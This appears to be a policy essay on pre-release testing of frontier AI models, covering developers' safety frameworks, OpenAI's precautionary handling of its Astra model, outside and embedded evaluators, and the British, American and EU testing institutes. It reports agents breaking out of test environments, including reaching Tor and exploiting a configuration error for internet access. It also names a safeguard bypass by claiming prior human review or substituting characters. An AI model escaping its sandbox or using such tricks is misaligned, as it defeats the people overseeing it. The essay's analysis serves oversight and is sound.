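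At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly discloses the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

In all these arrangements, people who want the product released on time have a large say in the decision. They may be right to allow a particular exception, but it would help if a second person who isn't responsible for the launch had to agree to it and record an end date for it.

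### The test comes before the protection

Most of these requirements take effect when a developer's tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, so the developer runs those tests before the framework requires strong security. At that point, staff and evaluators may already be using a helpful-only copy under protections chosen for a weaker model.

One remedy is a safety buffer, which means acting while the model still falls some way short of the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used effective compute, the amount of computation in training adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, and it set the warning line so that a model that passed should be at least a sixfold increase away from danger. The next test would therefore come with some room to spare:

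6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

This margin depends on testers bringing out everything the model can do. If they miss some of its ability, a model that seems to be six times short of danger may be only three times short. It would then become dangerous after a threefold increase, before the next test at a fourfold increase. Any error larger than a factor of 1.5 uses up the margin. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

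A wide buffer also forces a company to pay for strong security before any model needs it, and a company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to narrow the buffer.

Developers can also test early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. An unfinished model is usually less dangerous, so testing it carries less risk and gives the company time to prepare. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a warning point. Reaching it called for more testing and faster work on protections but did not automatically raise the security level. Early tests can miss abilities that come from later training, better tools or longer thinking time.

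Google combines the two ideas by setting alert thresholds below its critical levels, intended to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

Regular assessments of a whole company make testing less dependent on release dates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Such assessments can find danger in a model with no release date, though a model may still become dangerous between assessments.

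The remaining approach is precautionary activation, in which the developer applies the stronger protections once it can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it put its ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is an example of precautionary activation. Several days of internal tests pointed to large advances in hacking and in long programming tasks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it published that conclusion the next day.

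OpenAI then treated Astra as Critical while it kept testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company applied its strictest security to all work with the model and extended its monitoring. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because they didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

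On 1 September OpenAI confirmed its Critical rating for Astra, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had started the stronger controls 25 days before it confirmed the rating.

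The precaution still came too late for the tests that prompted it. Those tests had some protection, because OpenAI had restricted code execution and internet access in its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But those restrictions were a response to an accident, and the framework's own trigger would have left the first tests under the older rules. The framework had lacked a security standard for Critical models since April 2025, and OpenAI developed one only as the first such model arrived.

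A developer could avoid this by requiring strong security for the first test of any model that could plausibly cross the next threshold. Sometimes the model would turn out not to need it, and the developer would have spent time and money unnecessarily. That is a smaller mistake than protecting a dangerous model too weakly, and a two-week test wastes little of either. Strong security is harder to justify for the whole of training, which can last months and involve many more people.

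Precaution can also make some tests unnecessary. Once a company treats a model as dangerous, a test that could only confirm that rating exposes a helpful-only copy without changing any decision. Testers' time is better spent testing for the next threshold up or checking whether the safeguards work.

### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI has published more detail about its arrangements with outside testers than the frameworks contain. It describes three kinds of work: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts.

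To test ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through complete biological scenarios of their own with a helpful-only model. They scored how much it would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and they distinguished detailed help with particular steps from summaries. OpenAI used their answers in deciding whether to deploy the models. The method is realistic, but it depends on experts imagining what a novice would fail to understand, and it gives a model without safeguards to people who already have much of the knowledge needed to misuse it.

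A methods review avoids that exposure. In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model and wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it by fine-tuning. The experiments needed computing power and expertise that few outsiders have, so OpenAI ran them itself and showed reviewers the method and records of the test runs. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations and at least partly dealt with all six that METR considered most urgent. One of these concerned a test on laboratory protocols that had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. A reviewer can find faults like that without using the model, but is less likely to discover an ability that the company never looked for.

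OpenAI gives outside assessors public or nearly finished models by default, and helpful-only versions or non-public information when an evaluation needs them. It offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

The contract excerpts OpenAI has released are stricter than that summary suggests. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that is not public when the evaluator wants to publish. A helpful-only version, which lacks the usual safeguards, normally never becomes public, so results from testing it stay confidential even after the ordinary product is released. The evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish them. In one excerpt, the confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets.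 Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, which could prevent an evaluator from explaining how restricted its work was.

These clauses help keep dangerous answers private, but they would also cover a harmless but embarrassing finding. The excerpts require evaluators to take reasonable steps against unauthorised use and disclosure, but contain nothing specific about sandboxes, passwords or when to stop a test.

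OpenAI acknowledged the need for clearer rules after models went beyond the limits set for them in tests by UK AISI and Irregular. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, monitoring, how login details are handled, when to stop a test, and how quickly testers report incidents. UK AISI had told OpenAI about the activity on 3 August, six days after detecting it.

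### Evaluators inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting some evaluators work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, which analyses their internals. The assessment protocols cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

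Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that limits access to six weeks, starting in early December. During that time, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts. OpenAI can screen the people Transluce sends for security risks and conflicts of interest. It also supplies the devices, so sensitive material can stay on its equipment.

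The restrictions on publication are heavier. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Readers will therefore learn nothing from the report about a dangerous model that OpenAI has not released, which is the case where outside scrutiny matters most. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and can state publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

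Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, and whether monitors would detect the subversion. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

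OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but also considers the promise unmet. Full employee access would be a poor security standard, however, because the principle of least privilege should limit employees' access too. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI decides which requests to grant, and an evaluator can appeal to the board's safety committee but not to anyone outside the organisation.

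Anthropic's policy has stricter independence rules for reviews of its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive an almost unredacted report and may publish criticism, including of the redactions. But Anthropic is required to hold such a review only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the trust requests one.

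### Guidance from developers and from evaluators

In its guidance on outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies three purposes, which Hurel and colleagues summarise as confirming that a developer's own tests are sound, applying independent methods, and supplying skills or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum presents outside work as a complement to internal assessment, both of what a model can do and of how well its safeguards work (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It recommends such work "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer.

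In an earlier report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) notes that evaluations differ greatly in the resources they use and the strength of their evidence. Developers can use these differences to limit exposure. If a test of the safeguarded model that uses few resources answers the question, they don't need to create a helpful-only version.

AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum rather than by a developer, sets out the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. Such a statement lets readers see whether security restrictions kept the evaluators from answering their question, though it doesn't protect model weights. To make one, evaluators must be free to disclose their terms, which the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's sample contract could prevent.

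An evaluator could follow both bodies' guidance and still need detailed rules for its machines and accounts. The Forum's report calls for secure assessments, but Hurel and colleagues' list of controls is more useful for deciding who must do what, because it divides the controls between developers and evaluators.

### What changed after July 2026

After the incidents of July 2026, developers changed their practices faster than their frameworks. The latest version of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July, before the break-ins became public. It narrowed the definition of automated research and let Anthropic restrict the most sensitive parts of a risk report to a group of at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Neither change concerned evaluators or sandboxes. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2025, also predates the incidents.

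OpenAI rated Astra under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal compliance document from May 2026, has chapters on security, outside experts and reporting serious incidents. On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this when the paper was published.

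Under OpenAI's current practice, described on 18 November, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

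The review before employees use a model closes part of the gap in the 2025 framework, where a High rating mainly restricted deployment. But the earliest tests take place in the research stage, before any review, so they depend on the sandbox, the monitors and the controls on testers' accounts being strong enough from the start.

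## How government institutes handle models before release

Besides reviewing their own models before release, leading American developers give them to the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and US CAISI, often with some safeguards off. Both institutes date from 2023 and need the companies' consent for access. The European Union's AI Office can demand access by law, but mainly to models already on the market.

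The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than US CAISI. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million, roughly a ninth as much.

### A government test, step by step

A test begins with a voluntary agreement. MeriTalk reports that US CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The centre later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's short announcement doesn't include the text of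 the agreements, so readers can't tell from it what the renegotiation changed, which models a company may hold back, or who is liable if one leaks.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In January he had declined to answer a parliamentary question about access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, saying that the government gives no "running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His July list didn't include xAI or Meta, so it remains unclear whether they share their models.

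The company then supplies a version of the model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from about a year after its founding, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for both the version intended for release and a helpful-only version. It also asks to be able to turn filters on and off and to fine-tune the model through an API. AISI doesn't always test with every safeguard removed. In the July 2026 exercises that went wrong, the models' hacking filters had been removed, but their refusal training was still in place.

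Where a model runs greatly affects security, and outsiders know little about it. UK AISI's agents worked in virtual machines on the institute's own research systems in July, but the weights probably stayed with the developers. The institute asks developers for a fine-tuning API and a promise not to log its prompts, and it would need neither if it ran its own copy of a model.

US CAISI's arrangements are harder to infer. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST. Classified networks are normally closed to the public internet, so a model on one can't run on a developer's ordinary servers. The company would have to install the model in a data centre approved for secret work, or hand over the weights. NIST didn't say which in its announcement. This is the most important gap in the public record, because a government centre with the weights of five companies' models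 would be a far more valuable target than one with only logins.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits who can use a model by dividing its staff into groups by role. Each group has a list of named members, who get only the access they need. AISI gives each main AI company one code name and each pre-release test another, so that an email about a test doesn't have to reveal which company is about to launch a model. It also hires people to try to break into its development systems, and it follows the government's rules for commercially sensitive information. AISI doesn't specify what vetting each group has to pass.

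In the United States, evaluators from across government may take part in tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of AI and national security specialists. When the taskforce began in 2024, its members included the Defense Department and the NSA. The number of people who can use a model during a test isn't public.

UK AISI tries to do as much work as possible before the model arrives. Its staff write and approve the experiments and draft the report, so that they can start testing as soon as they have the model. They then work through up to three tiers of testing.

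| Tier | What the testers do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Run automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| 2, standard | Try by hand to draw out abilities, develop new attacks, and consult some experts | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | Have experts question the model at length, and sometimes run uplift studies | Several weeks |

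A worrying or surprising result at one tier leads to testing at the next. This saves time and helps security, because more people get access to an unguarded model only when there is a reason. But a light test can miss an ability that a longer one would find, and the institute admits it doesn't know how often this happens. It also called the tiers an ideal it had not yet reached. It had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have left little time for anything above the first tier.

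Testing leaves records on the institute's computers. UK AISI wants developers not to log its prompts, because the logs could reveal its tests to them, and techUK (2024) reports that the institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. If a developer agrees not to log the prompts, the institute may hold the only full set of transcripts, including any dangerous answers. Its published accounts give no date for deleting the transcripts. It evidently keeps them for some time, because it reviewed all 122 runs of the July exercise and began to audit earlier tests.

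By late 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models and had shared the results mostly within government and with developers, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. US CAISI's total of more than 40 isn't comparable because it counts evaluations instead of models. Both institutes also test models after release. UK AISI sometimes publishes quickly, as when it released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Star reports that no other government body outside the United States had received the model for safety testing.

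Testers may not tell a developer everything they learned. UK AISI wrote in its early account that it was still working out how to tell a company about findings that might be relevant to national security.

Public documents contain the least information about how access ends. On 28 July, UK AISI disabled its staff's access to its most capable models, so it can at least close accounts from its own side. Eastern Eye reports that the institute then suspended further tests of Anthropic's Mythos model and informed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and data protection regulator. Neither institute's published account describes how a test normally ends, including who turns off the accounts, whether the developer checks, and whether anyone deletes the helpful-only copy.

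UK AISI designed its early security rules mainly to stop secrets from leaking, and they did little to stop agents from getting out. General security monitoring detected the July activity through traffic to Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No system monitored the test itself. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. All its other evaluations already had finer network controls.

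### Who decides where an unreleased model goes

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Its 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, close to the 20-working-day minimum that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for outside evaluators.

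The government has also used compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice. US CAISI is part of the same department, so a company considering refusing a voluntary test is dealing with an agency whose parent department can block its products.

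Export controls can also restrict who works on a model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a rule could exclude foreign employees of an American evaluator as well as foreign institutes.

In July the Trump administration began choosing which companies and other organisations could access the newest models, two people told CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. But OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and companies may find such requests hard to refuse.

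In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report that Stan summarises. The request was meant to make US systems secure before partners received the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

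The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained access after 17 days. That matches the time between the two news reports, so the interruption was probably longer, at least for Mythos 5.1.

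Once Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models were on sale, UK AISI could test them as any customer could. But if it had relied on that access, it would have lost the chance to test them before release, and perhaps the chance to test versions without safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, so the institute could not buy access to it as an ordinary customer.

The American position has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in government systems, it makes sense to fix those flaws before more people get the model, and testing in one country at a time limits the number of accounts with access. But if US agencies use their full 30 days and the British institute, which is better funded, has to wait for them to finish, it will get no time to test the model before release.

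Very little is public about the American testing framework. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders have no official account of which agencies receive unreleased models, how they store them or how long they can keep them. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. Agencies that test those models can also have security incidents, as UK AISI did.

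### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials the legal power that the British and American institutes lack. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

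| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Demand a developer's documentation and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | Demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test it | When the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk |
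| Corrective measures | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary; a demand to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a developer breaks the rules or refuses access, intentionally or through negligence |

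These powers are better suited to an investigation than to a routine test before launch. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer may learn during training that a model will meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, and must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission may therefore know that such a model exists before it can demand to test it.

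The Act also requires the officials to request only the data they strictly need, protect it with adequate security, and delete it once they no longer need it. Neither NIST's announcement nor UK AISI's early account contains a comparable rule on deletion.

To manage the risks of models before release, the EU relies on its Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that signed the safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could become a loophole if companies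 set the qualifications too high.

Evaluators must have suitable information-security procedures to qualify. They should get as much access as the test needs, which can include fine-tuning, token probabilities and the model's internal activity. These features separate the higher access levels from AL1. After release, companies should also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

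The code's security rules apply to the unreleased weights. At a minimum, a company must protect them from insiders and from outside attackers who don't work for a state. It should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt them, check the background of anyone who might gain access to them, and have outsiders review its security. Because these rules bind the developer, the protection of any copy given to a government would depend on that government's own rules.

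### What governments bring to a test

Governments can use information that private testers never see. The AI Security Institute argues that a state evaluator can use intelligence about real attackers in its tests, and that a detailed account of how an attack might unfold often depends on highly sensitive facts. Suppose a terrorist group has failed several times at the same step in making a weapon. A private biologist would have to guess which step mattered, but officials who know about the failures can check whether a model solves that step without telling the developer why.

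Governments can also help developers protect models. *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint British government research programme, involving UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, on securing the computers that hold model weights. RAND thought companies would need this kind of help to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

Tests by both institutes have found faults. US CAISI found that people could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters, and Anthropic fixed both problems, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. These findings are good evidence that the testing is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that a government has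 to do it, since a skilled private tester could have found the character trick. Tests that relied on government intelligence would be stronger evidence of that need, but they are the least likely to become public.

Security clearances, like other vetting, help against dishonest staff but not against stolen logins or escaping agents.

### One target for several companies' models

An institute that tests every leading model gives attackers one place to look for all of them. Suppose five companies each use a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 2% chance of a breach that exposes the model it is testing. (The figures are invented.) If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10%:

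1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

If five companies each give one model to a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 2% chance of a breach, an average of 0.1 models will be exposed. The average is the same if all five companies use one institute with a 2% chance of a breach, because a breach is less likely but exposes five models. Using one institute therefore lowers the average only if the institute is harder to break into than an ordinary evaluator. Its security staff and government support should make it harder. But spies will put more effort into a target that holds five models, and they may commit resources that no single model would justify.

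Companies use the institutes as well as private evaluators, so government testing adds to the risk from private testing instead of replacing it. The size of the added risk depends on what the institute holds. A developer could cancel a stolen UK AISI login but not a stolen copy of the weights. US CAISI could reassure people by publishing whether it ever takes custody of weights, which would reveal nothing about a model. The matrix from Hurel and colleagues is little help here because it leaves out government evaluators.

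### Offensive use of the findings

A helpful-only model that can find unknown software flaws is as useful to an intelligence agency as to a criminal. The agency might use the model, or keep quiet about a flaw the model found during a test. Britain and the United States both have procedures for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. NIST's announcement doesn't explain whether such procedures cover flaws found in a test, and it mentions no rule against participating agencies using what they learn in their own operations. The NSA was among the first to hear when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026.

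Agencies can buy access to AI models instead of getting it through testing, but a company can attach conditions to a sale. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, according to SecureWorld. A military that can't buy a less restricted model has a reason to want the versions that companies supply for testing. A written limit on the use of those versions would protect both the company and US CAISI, because developers will share less if they expect officials to use the models for anything other than testing.

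No public evidence shows that either institute has passed a test model or its findings to people planning attacks. Such a transfer would probably be secret, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Secrecy and political pressure

Some secrecy is necessary, since a list of the tests a model failed could guide an attacker. But officials have also withheld facts that would be of little use to one. In January the minister refused to name the companies that share models with UK AISI, although their names would probably not help a thief much. The minister named three of them in July.

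Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet UK AISI but received no confirmation until September, for a date that fell in a parliamentary recess. UK AISI was more open about its own accident. It published a detailed report in a little over a week and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

US CAISI is more exposed to political pressure. It has no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up his shares in the company to become the centre's director, but lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers had expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it continued its tests.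 Because its leadership and powers can change so quickly, the centre is not ideally placed to reach conclusions that the administration dislikes.

British MPs want firmer rules. In February 2026 Narayan defended the existing system to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) inquiry, explaining that most British regulators check compliance after release, while UK AISI works with developers beforehand. After the July incidents, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him in its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. He has not ruled out legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy. It also notes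 that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when UK AISI judges a model less safe than they do.

A legal power would help if a company refused to cooperate, but it might not have helped in September. Researchers had warned Parliament in July that Britain couldn't count on access to the most advanced models (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Most of these models belong to American companies. If British law required a company to hand over a model and American export controls forbade it, the company would probably obey the American government, which can stop all its sales.

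Compulsory access would also give the institute more models without safeguards, so any new law should set the terms on which it holds them. The law could require a closing date for every account, set a deadline for deleting transcripts, and ban the use of test models in intelligence operations. A parliamentary committee with access to secret evidence could check the institute's compliance without making the test results public.
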